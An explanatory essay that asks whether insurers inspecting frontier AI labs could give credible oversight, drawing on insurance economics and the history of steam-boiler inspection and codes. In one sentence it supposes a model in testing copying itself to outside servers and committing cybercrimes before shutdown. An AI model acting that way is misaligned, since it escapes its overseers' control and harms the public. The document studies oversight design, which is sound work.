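# Could insurance-backed inspection provide credible oversight of frontier AI labs?

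## What is insurance-backed inspection, and what would make it credible?

Insurance-backed inspection is an arrangement in which a firm must pass an insurer's inspections to get cover, keep it, or pay less for it. The classic case is steam boiler insurance. Private organizations inspected boilers and paid out when an insured one exploded, beginning in Britain in the 1850s and in the United States in 1866, where the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company led the way. Engineers and legislators later adopted many of these organizations' rules.

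Some scholars and companies now want insurers to inspect frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites boiler inspection as a precedent. Weil criticizes a rival scheme in which a government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to certify AI developers against set safety outcomes. Under most versions of that scheme, the developer picks and pays its own certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Weil argues that an insurer has a reason to be accurate because it loses money if it clears a lab that goes on to do harm. Whether this incentive is strong enough depends on how insurance works and on what kind of harm the lab might do.

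### How insurance works

Take an invented firm, a laundry that runs a steam boiler. In any year there is a 1% chance that the boiler bursts, and a burst does $200,000 of damage to the neighbours, for which the laundry is liable. The expected loss is the probability times the damage:

0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000 a year

The owner would rather pay a known sum than run this risk, so he buys liability insurance, which pays the people whom a policyholder harms. His policy has a deductible of $10,000, so the laundry pays the first $10,000 of any loss itself. The insurer expects to pay an average of $1,900 a year, which is 1% of the remaining $190,000, and charges a premium of $2,500. The extra $600 covers staff, profit and the capital the insurer must hold for years when claims are high.

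The policy also has a limit, the most the insurer will pay, which here is $500,000. If a freak explosion did $700,000 of damage, the laundry would pay the first $10,000, the insurer the next $500,000, and the laundry the remaining $190,000. Finally, an exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. For example, the insurer pays nothing if the owner had tied down the safety valve.

One such policy is a gamble for the insurer, but selling many makes its total losses more predictable. With 1,000 laundries on its books, the insurer expects ten bursts a year, and if the bursts are independent, it will see between four and sixteen in about nineteen years out of twenty. For worse years it buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It gives part of its premiums to a reinsurer, which pays all claims above, say, $3 million in a year. Pooling gives little protection if losses are correlated, meaning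 they tend to hit many policyholders at once, as they would if one foundry had sold bad iron plate to every laundry in the pool.

### Where the incentives go wrong

The owner can also choose how careful to be. Suppose the 1% chance of a burst assumes that he spends $1,000 a year on cleaning the boiler and testing its valve, and that skipping this doubles the chance to 2%. Without insurance, the maintenance is worthwhile because $1,000 removes $2,000 of expected loss. With insurance at a flat premium, he bears only the $10,000 deductible, so the maintenance saves him only $100 (1% of $10,000) and he stops doing it. This weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard.

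In theory, inspection solves this problem. If an inspector can see whether the boiler is clean, the insurer can charge a careless laundry an extra $1,900, the amount it expects the carelessness to cost. Skipping maintenance then costs the owner $1,900 in extra premium and $100 in expected deductibles, for a total of $2,000, the same as when he had no insurance.

Much therefore depends on what the inspector can see. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) distinguishes between physical equipment and conduct. An insurer can cheaply check that a power company has installed a safety device, but it may have no good way to tell how well the company trains the people who operate its nuclear plant. If it can't tell, being insured weakens the company's motive to train them.

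The insurer's inability to see how careful its customers are also produces adverse selection, in which the customers most eager to buy are those most likely to claim. If half the laundries are careless and the insurer cannot tell which half, it has to charge everyone the average, $3,450. This overcharges careful owners by $950 and undercharges careless ones by the same amount. Some careful owners drop out, which raises the average risk among those who stay, and so the premium rises too. In the worst case, this continues until only careless laundries remain and each pays $4,400. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper on the businesses that use AI, attributes both problems to insurers' inability to see which models their customers run, how they govern them, or whether the safety controls they claim to have exist.

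Some firms have too little at stake even before they buy insurance. A firm worth $1 billion that could cause $50 billion of harm can lose at most a fiftieth of that amount, so the threat of damages deters it too little. Firms that cannot pay the full damages a court could award are called judgment-proof. Shavell gives the example of a power company with $100 million of assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety. The problem is milder where the law holds only negligent firms liable, because a firm can then avoid liability by taking proper care. For AI labs, the relevant figure is how much victims could collect after a disaster, which may be far less than investors thought the company was worth the week before. Weil uses liquidation value as the measure, and thinks the largest harms would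 greatly exceed it.

Insurance can restore some of the missing incentive. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 of assets and a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, he faces an expected liability of only $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, so he bears five times as much of the expected harm. A precaution that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is then worth $500 to him instead of $100, provided that the insurer can observe the precaution and adjusts the premium to match.

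If the insurer cannot observe care, Shavell finds, compulsory cover generally makes people less careful, and the government may do better to require a minimum level of assets from anyone who takes up the activity. Judgment-proof parties also have little desire to buy cover. In the 1986 paper, someone with $30,000 who insures fully against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of his premium on losses he would never have had to bear. This reluctance is why proposals to insure large AI risks so often include a legal mandate.

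### What an insurer can do, and why it would bother

Insurers have many ways to change how a policyholder behaves, and premiums are only the most obvious. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, describes them, as does a shorter version for the Cato Institute. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium for owners who fit Lojack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car easier to recover. An insurer can also write conditions into the policy, such as requiring an engineer to test a laundry's valve every six months. It can inspect, as pollution insurers do when they send engineers to see how an operator has built a landfill and disposes of the waste. It can also refuse cover, which effectively closes a firm in a trade where nobody can work without it.

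After an accident, the insurer can deny the claim if the owner broke the policy's conditions or lied on the application. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that this is a cheap way to check honesty. The insurer takes most applicants at their word and investigates only the few who later claim. This works less well when the losses fall on third parties, because the victims of a firm that lied may find that nobody can pay them.

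Insurers also try to make whole industries safer. Car insurers fund safety research, including an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings, and have lobbied governments for stricter rules, such as mandatory airbags.

Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, give a reason to take an insurer's safety advice more seriously than a consultant's. Insurers "bond their advice". An insurer pays for a covered loss however good or bad its advice was, whereas a consultant pays only if somebody proves that the consultant was negligent and that this caused the loss.

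But why would an insurer want fewer explosions? If boilers never burst, nobody would buy boiler insurance. Over the life of a policy the answer is easy: the premium is already in, so every burst that the inspectors prevent saves the insurer $190,000. Over a longer stretch Ben-Shahar and Logue rely on competition. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that a customer's willingness to reduce risk helps an insurer pick out the good customers. He also notes that a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own, has the plainest motive of all, because its owners and its customers are the same people. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business, though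 he did the research without its money.)

These are motives to pay out less, which is not quite the same as reducing harm. Avraham and Porat's *The Dark Side of Insurance* describes insurers who cut their own costs by shifting losses on to policyholders or victims. An insurer also has no financial reason to care about damage beyond the policy limit. If it has insured the laundry for $500,000, it owes the same amount whether an explosion does $600,000 of damage or $6 million. Trout uses "net regulatory effect" to mean the reduction in harm that remains after subtracting moral hazard, and scholars disagree about how often insurance has such an effect.

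### What could go wrong at a frontier lab

A frontier lab trains a model on data, tests it, tries to fix the problems it finds, and sells access to the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. They also stress that a model can do harm without being released, because staff use it internally and someone may steal it.

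Much of the harm from AI will be everyday harm, mostly to users. For example, a chatbot might give someone faulty advice or reproduce a passage of a copyrighted book. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) reports that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Such cases are grave, but they are "everyday" in the sense that each claim is small relative to an insurer's funds and more are likely.

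Another category is large accidents and large-scale misuse, which *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) starts at about $100 million in losses. An AI coding agent might introduce a bug into a platform that thousands of businesses depend on. A model still in testing might copy itself to outside servers and commit several major cybercrimes before anyone shut it down, or terrorists might use a model to help make a biological weapon. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and that of the 2024 CrowdStrike computer outage at tens of billions.

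Nobody could compensate for the most extreme harms. Weil includes here losses that would bankrupt any defendant and exceed what insurers could pay, and catastrophes in which the courts could not function. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and he thinks an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. The worst case is human extinction, which would leave no one to pay or to sue. Boiler insurers never had to consider such losses, because a boiler explosion was a local event.

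### Six tests of credible oversight

Oversight is credible when outsiders have good reason to believe what the overseer reports, and when a bad report changes what the lab does. Brundage and colleagues, writing about auditors rather than insurers, call for expertise, access, independence, a wide scope and clear reporting. An overseer that sells insurance also needs some power over the lab and must be accountable to people other than its customers.

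- Competence: the inspectors have to know enough about AI models, computer security and the running of a lab to recognize danger when they are looking at it.
- Access: they need to see what the lab keeps from the public, which for Brundage and colleagues includes the insides of models, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They also need to keep coming back, because a finding about an AI system can go out of date within days or weeks.
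- Independence: a lab should not be able to get a kinder report by shopping around among inspectors, by threatening to take its business elsewhere, or by dangling a job.
- Leverage: a lab that fails an inspection must stand to lose something it would miss. A surcharge of a few million dollars means little to a company that raises billions, while losing the right to release a model would mean a lot.
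- Coverage of the risks that matter: inspectors could do flawless work on everyday harms and never look at the large or uncompensable ones. "Coverage" here means what they examine, which may be more or less than what the policy pays for.
- Accountability to the public: much of the danger falls on people who never signed the policy, and they need some way to learn what the inspectors found and to challenge it. CSIS voices the worry that private insurers are not democratically accountable and need not weigh any public interest beyond their own losses. This test pulls against access, since a lab will show more to inspectors who publish less.

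## How did boiler insurers learn to inspect, and how did they use premiums?

A steam boiler is a closed iron vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. It bursts when the pressure grows too great for its weakest part. In the 1850s many owners and coroners' juries did not believe the explanation was that simple. Inspectors look for weak parts, so inspection made no sense to anyone who thought an explosion was an act of God.

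### Why boilers burst

Most of the force of a boiler explosion comes from the water. Under pressure, water stays liquid well above its ordinary boiling point. When a plate tears and the pressure falls, part of this water flashes into steam, which widens the tear and hurls the pieces. In July 1867, one of the two boilers at a cotton mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, burst, flew through two brick walls and came to rest about 200 yards away. The blast drove the other boiler through the wall of the mill. Six people died, including an eleven-year-old boy on his first day at work, according to Winpenny's *Mill Hands and Boilers*.

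The best early evidence on causes comes from *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) by Marten, chief engineer to a company that inspected and insured boilers in the English Midlands. By 1866 he had listed 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He could not settle on a cause for 397 of them. He attributed 145 of the rest to worn-out or corroded metal, 137 to excessive pressure, 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs, 119 to the collapse of tubes inside the boiler, 114 to overheating (from low water or otherwise), and nine to lightning, fires and gas.

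Corrosion thins the plate until it can no longer hold the ordinary working pressure. Marten dreaded this cause most, because the thinning can't be reversed. It was also easy to miss, because owners covered their boilers to keep the heat in. One set of boilers was covered with ashes, and rain and small leaks made the tops dangerously thin in less than two years. Some owners plugged corrosion holes with wooden pegs.

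The water in a boiler cools the plates above the fire, so a plate that loses contact with it overheats, softens and bulges. This happens when the water runs low, or when scale, the hard crust that impure water leaves behind, keeps the water off the metal. In one boiler that exploded at Dudley in 1864, Marten found three inches of scale over a half-inch plate that had stretched until it was about a sixteenth of an inch thick.

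A safety valve is supposed to open before the pressure becomes dangerous. In the simplest kind, a weight holds the valve shut, so anyone who wants more power from an engine can add weight. Peter Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that some attendants used bricks. The factory inspector Robert Baker doubted in 1859 that one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at. He knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

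People often blamed explosions on grander causes than these. According to the official history of HSB, the Hartford company's present-day successor, most Americans dismissed explosions as "acts of god" and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two. Others thought that steam could break down into explosive gases inside the boiler. A jury at Leicester accepted this theory in 1866, although Marten thought that the manhole had weakened the shell. British coroners' juries almost always returned a verdict of accidental death, and the engineer William Fairbairn complained that owners took such verdicts "as a licence for a repetition of neglect".

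The Lancaster inquest heard plenty of evidence of neglect. The boiler was seventeen months old and its maker had already patched it three times. After the last repair, the superintendent told staff to keep the pressure below about 75 pounds per square inch, yet it was between 100 and 115 when the boiler burst. The engineer, who died, had warned the mill girls that the boiler might burst. A professor of mechanics suggested that the iron was weak, and also that nitrous oxide had combined with hydrogen. The jury, with one member dissenting, blamed nobody and attributed the explosion to unknown causes. A court later held the owners liable.

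Marten later traced all but eight of 219 British explosions over four years in the late 1860s to three kinds of cause: 95 to faulty construction or repair, 62 to faults that only a periodic examination would reveal, and 54 to faults that a careful attendant should have prevented. He concluded that regular examination would have caught nearly all the faults. His employer sold such examinations, so he had an incentive to reach that conclusion, but he named physical causes that another engineer could check.

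### Manchester tries inspection without insurance

Fairbairn turned this view into an organization. He often gave expert evidence at inquests, and at one in Stockport in 1851 he said that some association, under local or national government, should keep registers of boilers. By 1853 he had dropped the government from the plan. He spent 1854 canvassing manufacturers in Manchester, and in January 1855 he and 271 steam users founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. He said openly that one of its purposes was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

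The association charged members £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler. In return, an inspector visited regularly and wrote a report, with one copy for the member and one for the association. The association insisted that it only gave advice and that owners remained fully responsible for their boilers. If a boiler burst after an inspector had passed it, the association lost no money.

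The association had competent inspectors, but it had no leverage over members who ignored them and no financial stake in whether the inspections were right. It also struggled to recruit. Only 271 of the 635 invited joined as founders, and Fairbairn later admitted that only a fraction of Manchester's boiler users ever enrolled. Bartrip reports that the lack of insurance put some users off. In 1859 the Steam Boiler Assurance Company opened in the same city and offered insurance along with inspections. Several rivals followed.

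The association objected that insurance would cause more accidents by encouraging carelessness that ought to be "punished rather than rewarded". Inspection was supposed to prevent this moral hazard. But many owners bought a token policy, for perhaps £100, as a cheap way to get inspections. With so little at stake, the insurer sometimes did not think an inspection worth the expense. The *Bradford Observer* suggested in 1879 that an insurer that had neglected to inspect should pay for the real damage.

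Nobody had settled who should pay when a boiler explosion killed workers or wrecked neighbouring houses. For much of the nineteenth century, liability insurance for harm to the public was considered contrary to public policy in Britain.

By 1864 competition from the insurers had hurt the association so badly that it agreed to accept financial liability if a boiler exploded after passing inspection. The association called this a guarantee, but Bartrip considers it effectively insurance. The change of policy shows that steam users preferred inspection combined with insurance, but not that the combination made them safer.

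### Hartford sells the two together

In 1857 a group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Polytechnic Club to discuss how science bore on everyday life, and they often talked about boilers. According to Munich Re, the German reinsurer that now owns HSB, they rejected theories that explosions had mysterious causes. They thought a boiler burst when the pressure inside exceeded its strength, so better materials, better design and regular inspection would prevent explosions. They then discussed at length the idea of combining inspection with insurance. Insurance would give owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected, and it would guarantee the quality of the inspections, since the company would have to pay for its inspectors' mistakes.

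The Civil War interrupted these plans. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was founded in 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,800 people. By early 1869 it had about 2,500 boilers in its care.

Hartford also had no American competitor for seventeen years, according to Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for actuaries from about 1916. The first rival opened in 1883 and soon failed. Until then, an owner whom Hartford turned down could not turn to a more lenient insurer, though he was usually free to go without insurance.

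### One inspection, from application to policy

Hartford Steam Boiler inspected boilers before it insured them, as a lawsuit reported in its own monthly journal, *The Locomotive*, illustrates. An agent had persuaded a Pennsylvania firm, A. & J. Groetzinger, to take out insurance, and they had set a date in July 1888 for the inspection. The boilers exploded the Friday before. The firm sued for $10,000, although it had no policy, had paid no premium and had not even signed an application, and the judge threw the case out.

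When the inspector arrived, he examined the outside of the boiler for leaks, cracks and corrosion, and tested the safety valve, the pressure gauge, the water-level gauge, and the blow-off, which the attendant used to clear out sediment. Gauges were often faulty. In January 1871 the company's inspectors found 54 pressure gauges out of order, with errors ranging from 15 pounds too low to 8 pounds too high. If a gauge read 15 pounds too low, the attendant could overload the boiler while believing the pressure was safe.

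The internal examination was more trouble. The owner had to let the boiler cool and empty it, and the inspector climbed in if there was room. He looked for scale, grooves and pitting, checked the braces that held the flat parts in place, and tested the plates by tapping them with a hammer. In February 1869 one inspector's hammer went straight through a corroded plate.

Inspectors also had to examine boilers themselves rather than rely on the staff's word. One engineer said he had cleaned his boilers three days earlier and objected to another examination. The inspector went in anyway and found sediment eight inches deep, extending more than four feet from the back and so hard that he needed a hammer and chisel to break it up.

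In the hydraulic test, the inspector filled the boiler with cold water and pumped it above its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails this test splits or leaks but does not explode. Marten thought the test excellent for checking the workmanship of a new boiler, and perhaps the only one available for boilers too cramped to enter. But it was a poor guide to the condition of an old boiler. He knew of some that had withstood twice their working pressure while dangerously corroded.

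American public inspectors relied on this hydraulic test. In the report for February 1869, which survives as Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, Hartford's president complained to his directors that state and city laws required only that test, so inspections missed scale and internal corrosion. He said that in places where annual inspections were enforced by law, his own inspectors had found many boilers as bad as the one with the hole.

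The complaint came from a company that sold a competing service, but independent evidence supports it. Robert Thurston, a professor at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, took boilers to remote places and blew them up on purpose. Winpenny reports that he found a boiler can explode at a lower pressure than it had withstood in the hydraulic test.

The Scientific American article *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, from March 1871, describes a typical month's work. That January, the company's inspectors made 522 visits and examined 1,030 boilers, some in more than one way. They examined 853 externally and 363 internally, and gave 106 the hydraulic test. Only about a third had the internal examination, which the company thought most important. The inspectors found 431 defects and classed 163 of them as dangerous, including 12 overloaded safety valves.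 They condemned two boilers, and found two engineers drunk on duty, who both lost their jobs.

After the visit, the owner received a written report. A surviving report from Hartford Steam Boiler (1907) covers two boilers owned by the city of Fort Worth, Texas. Inspector T. P. Ware examined them on 11 October, and the company's St. Louis office sent the letter eight days later. It has one paragraph headed "internally" and another headed "externally". Inside, Ware found tight bracing, sound seams, and no scale, corrosion or pitting. Outside, he found no leaks, and all the fittings worked.

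The company insured a boiler only if it was in good repair, so an owner who received a bad report had to repair the boiler or do without insurance. Its inspectors condemned four boilers in February 1869, and the owners began replacing all four. If the inspectors missed a defect in a boiler the company then insured, the company paid for the resulting damage. When an insured boiler in Providence ruptured slightly that month, an inspector went to examine it at once and the company paid for the repair.

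These reports show that an applicant who ignored an inspector got no policy, but neither the 1869 nor the 1871 report mentions an existing policyholder who lost his insurance for letting his boiler decay.

Hartford liked to point out how well its own boilers did. In January 1871, nine serious explosions killed 99 people in the United States, 87 of them on one Mississippi steamer, and Hartford insured none of the boilers. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company insured only some of the country's boilers and had turned away the bad ones.

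### Where the premium went

In its early years, Hartford charged between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured each year, with a minimum of $30. Fitch gives the example of a plant with two boilers. The owner insures each boiler for $750 and his machinery and buildings for $2,500, for a total of $4,000. He pays 1%, or $40 a year, at a steam pressure of 80 pounds. The rate rises in steps to 1.5%, or $60, at higher pressures.

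Boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection, their largest single expense. That left around $20 of a $40 premium for claims, agents' commissions, administration and profit. Fitch gives no separate figure for claims, but they must have come to less than half of premiums. A boiler policy was closer to a maintenance contract with a guarantee attached than to the invented laundry's policy in the previous section, where the insurer expected to pay out $1,900 of a $2,500 premium.

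Fitch thought inspection was worth its cost. In his experience, careful inspection steadily lowered the share of premiums paid out in claims, while an insurer that cut its spending on inspection risked a much larger rise in its losses. He gives no figures to support either point.

Hartford could see how careful its customers were, but the record does not show it charging the careless ones more. Its early rates rose with steam pressure, which is a feature of the plant and not a measure of its upkeep, and even pressure had stopped mattering much by the early 1880s. By about 1916 Fitch's preferred formula for the basic annual premium, in dollars, was:

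premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10 × N × M

Here N is the number of boilers, M is the sum insured in thousands of dollars, and L is an adjustment for the district, since inspectors had to travel further in the South and West. The first two terms cover inspection and overheads, and the other two cover losses. Insuring three boilers for $30,000 would cost $75 + $60 + $9, or $144, plus the district adjustment. The formula does not take into account whether the boilers are clean or corroded.

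Fitch did want insurers to take account of the type of boiler and the kind of business. Sawmill boilers exploded more often than those of street railways and power companies, partly because sawmill owners looked after them badly, but the railways and power companies produced above-average financial losses. This is still grading by class, so a sawmill owner who kept his boiler well maintained would be in a bad class anyway.

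Insurers got individual owners to repair their boilers by refusing to cover any that weren't in good repair. Differences in premium were probably too small to have this effect. For Fitch's two-boiler plant, the lowest rate, 1%, and the highest, 1.5%, differed by $20 a year, and few owners would have replaced a boiler worth several hundred dollars to save that. Refusing cover could persuade an owner who wanted a policy, and it meant the company didn't have to work out how much more likely a corroded boiler was to burst than a sound one.

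Refusing coverage had no effect on owners who did not want insurance. Railway locomotives had a terrible record of explosions that wrecked tracks, trains and nearby buildings, and Fitch notes that most of their boilers were uninsured.

Large disasters were a separate problem. For decades insurers considered roughly $5,000 of cover per boiler enough, but by 1916 a single policy could run to several hundred thousand dollars and cover deaths and injuries. The 1905 explosion and fire at Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. Fitch believed that nobody could calculate the frequency of such disasters, just as nobody could predict earthquakes from past ones. He meant part of the ten-cent charge in his formula to cover them, and insurers increasingly bought reinsurance, but he thought the wisest protection was the best possible inspection service.

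### What the insurers did with their records

Boiler insurers learned to inspect mostly by counting explosions. When Marten began to study explosions, he found hardly any usable records. Newspapers described the damage at length but left out the boiler's construction, size and working pressure. He wanted engineers to collect records of explosions as lawyers collect cases, and he gave a copy of his index to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers so others could add to it.

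Hartford counted defects as well as explosions, so it could learn from boilers that had not burst. Its inspectors sorted the defects into standard categories, such as "burned plates" or "internal grooving", and the company published the totals every month. The report for February 1869 had 14 categories, and by November 1889 there were 23. Inspectors examined 9,204 boilers that November and found 8,746 defects. In all of 1889, they found 105,187 defects and condemned 478 boilers.

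By 1915 the figures were good enough to separate common faults from dangerous ones, as the table Fitch reprints for that year shows. Scale and sediment made up nearly 40% of all defects, but the inspectors called only about 5% of those cases dangerous. Defective tubes and flues were much rarer, but the inspectors called 44% of them dangerous. They also classed all 40 boilers without a pressure gauge as dangerous.

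However, inspectors had to judge which defects were "dangerous". They applied the word to 12% of defects in February 1869, 38% in January 1871 and 8% in November 1889. Boilers can hardly have changed enough in two years to explain the rise between 1869 and 1871, so it must be partly due to which boilers the company happened to visit and how strict its inspectors were. The monthly tallies are therefore not a reliable measure of how safe American boilers were.

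Hartford Steam Boiler also published accounts of explosions across the country, whether or not it had insured the boiler. It numbered each explosion and described it in a paragraph, giving the place, the type of plant, the victims and, where known, the cause. Its editors admitted that they relied largely on newspapers and that casualty figures were often vague. Even so, the list showed which types of plant had the most explosions. Sawmills and other woodworking mills ranked first in 1880, with 47 of 170, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

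Inspection required a permanent staff. Hartford paid its inspectors a salary and employed chief inspectors in cities from New York to San Francisco. In most of these cities, the general agent who sold the policies was a different person or firm from the chief inspector. This arrangement gave some protection against the temptation to pass a bad boiler to make a sale.

Boiler owners received advice based on the inspectors' experience. One superintendent had an alarm that whistled when the water level was too low or too high. After several harmless high-water alarms, he stopped worrying when he heard it. *The Locomotive* advised its readers to remove the high-water float so that the whistle would always mean danger.

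Other advice concerned design. In February 1890 the journal compared two rules for the strength of flat, unsupported boiler ends. Samuel Nicholls, an English foreman, had burst several such ends to test their strength. One gave way at 280 pounds per square inch, where his own rule predicted 270 and the engineer William Rankine's predicted 43. The editors did not simply adopt Nicholls's rule, because he had tested only a narrow range of sizes. They advised engineers to avoid flat ends wherever possible and use domed ones, whose strength was better understood. The company set out its requirements for boiler design, manufacture and maintenance in specifications that became known as the Hartford Standards.

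## How did insurers' rules become codes and law, and did boilers get safer?

The insurer Hartford drew up the Hartford Standards for building boilers in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later as its Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications, according to Brennan in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. The standards were still voluntary, so a manufacturer could ignore them, and an owner who did not want insurance could buy the cheapest boiler available. Meanwhile, the typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a short history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

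### A boiler that passed inspection

In March 1905 the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shut down its newer boiler, which the New England Historical Society says needed maintenance, and lit an old reserve boiler. It exploded the next morning, 20 March. Part of the factory collapsed with about 200 people inside, and the wreckage caught fire. Fifty-eight people died.

According to *The Brockton Boiler Explosion*, which Hartford published in *The Locomotive* that April, the boiler had been inspected and insured since its construction in 1891. Hartford's inspector had examined the inside twelve weeks before the explosion, found no defects and pronounced it safe. Massachusetts law already required a fusible plug, a piece of soft metal that melts and lets the steam escape if the water drops too far. The plug was found unmelted, so the water had not run low.

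The probable cause was a crack in a lap joint. To make this kind of joint, a boilermaker bends a plate into a cylinder, overlaps the edges and rivets them together. A crack can start on the hidden face where the two layers touch and run most of the way through the plate before anything shows or leaks. Five boiler experts told the inquest that no known test could find such a crack. Three worked for insurers, which had an interest in that answer, but the two state inspectors agreed. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible, but put the moral blame on "the man who devised this particular type of boiler".

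Hartford described lap-joint cracks as a well-known danger, but it had continued to insure boilers with lap joints. An insurer that refused them all would have turned away a lot of business that a rival could take. When inspectors cannot see a defect, the remedy is to change the design, and a rule that binds every manufacturer does this more reliably than one insurer's refusal to cover the old design.

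### The boiler with twenty-two stamps

After two years of legislative work, Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. The rules included guidelines for plugs and rivets and, for example, limited the pressure in cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch.

Other states made their own rules, and a manufacturer who sold across state lines had to satisfy all of them. C. E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, once saw a boiler with twenty-two stamps on it, one for each state standard it met. The stamps took time and money without making the boiler stronger, which gave boiler makers a commercial reason to want a single code, even a strict one.

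Edward Meier, who proposed the national code, was president of ASME in 1911. He also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association, as ASME notes. The committee's chairman, the consulting engineer John Stevens, had sat on the Massachusetts board. Brennan lists seven other members: two boiler manufacturers, two professors, a steel producer, a mechanical engineer and one insurance engineer, William Boehm. The insurer Hartford Steam Boiler says its standards "quickly became the specifications" for boilers. Insurers supplied the first widely shared specifications, but they held only one of the eight seats on the committee that wrote the code that became law.

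Histories date the first code to either 1914 or 1915. ASME called it the 1914 Edition but published it in 1915, as a book of 114 small pages.

Some engineers and company officials thought the ASME boiler code was too complicated or too much like regulation. Some manufacturers disliked its limits on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest against "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. Parker was right that the code would lead to state control, because ASME needed state legislatures to make it compulsory.

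Uniform rules were also of little use if each state applied them differently. At the code's centenary, ASME's president said that there was at first no system for applying it uniformly. In 1919 the officials in charge of boiler inspection formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to provide one. One of its leaders, C. O. Myers, described its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Manufacturers registered each boiler with the Board for a fee of 25 cents to $3, depending on the boiler's power. Inspectors who met the Board's standard received a commission that other states could recognize. By 1924, 338 inspectors held commissions, 75 manufacturers could register boilers, and 20,000 boilers carried the Board's stamp.

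### Who employs the inspector?

American states that made boiler inspection compulsory needed many inspectors, and insurers already employed them. The states therefore accepted insurers' inspections in place of their own, but kept the power to make and enforce the rules.

South Carolina's Boiler Safety Act of 2005 is a late example, and a clear one because it runs only a few pages. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors printed the full text in its bulletin. A new boiler must follow the ASME code or another nationally recognized one, and its maker must register it with the National Board. Once boilers are running, owners must have high-pressure ones inspected every year, with an internal examination if possible, and most heating boilers every two years.

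"Special inspectors" do this work. They must pass an examination that follows the National Board's requirements, or already hold its commission or an equivalent certificate from another state. The state certifies and can discipline them, but the Act forbids it to pay them. They may inspect boilers that their own companies insure or operate, so a large firm that runs boilers can use its own certified staff. Owners prove that an inspection took place by sending the state either an inspector's report or an insurance certificate showing that the boiler passed.

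If a report shows that a boiler doesn't meet the rules, the state can order repairs by a set date. It can also order the owner to stop using a boiler if an inspection shows that faulty installation or a bad repair has made it unsafe. Fines run up to $5,000 for each violation and up to $100 a day for ignoring a written notice.

This arrangement changes an insurer's leverage. When inspection was voluntary, an owner who disliked the inspector's report could drop his insurance and keep running his boiler. Now he has to find another certified inspector, and the state can see if he hasn't filed a report. The insurer still chooses, pays and supervises the person who decides whether its own customer passes, so the public relies on the examination, the threat of discipline and the insurer's wish to avoid claims.

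South Carolina was the last state to pass such a law, after thirty years and twenty bills. Businesses that used the equipment opposed regulation, but the National Board also faults the law's supporters for doing too little to win over legislators and for apparently holding no formal meetings with those businesses until 2004. Without a law, nobody had to report accidents, so supporters had no state accident statistics to show legislators. The bill that passed left out pressure vessels (tanks that hold pressure but have no fire), whose owners had resisted most. While it was before the legislature, a boiler explosion in Columbia killed an operator, Tommy Jarvis, and his family lobbied for the bill.

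### Britain investigates explosions instead

British inspection bodies wanted to keep the state out of boiler inspection. In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill to have the Board of Trade, a government department, register and inspect boilers. The Manchester Steam Users' Association responded with a milder proposal that every coroner call two independent engineers to the inquest when a boiler killed somebody. The National Boiler Insurance Company also supported expert evidence. Bartrip reports that both expected such evidence to reduce explosions and so discourage government intervention. Board members of another insurer went to London to lobby, and the bill failed without a debate.

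Parliament then appointed a committee to study the question. Its chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee. In 1871 Parliament's committee rejected compulsory inspection, arguing that preventable explosions were too rare to justify it and that owners would feel less responsible for safety once an official had approved their boilers. The association had once made the same moral hazard argument against insurance. Parliament's committee did recommend an official investigation of every explosion.

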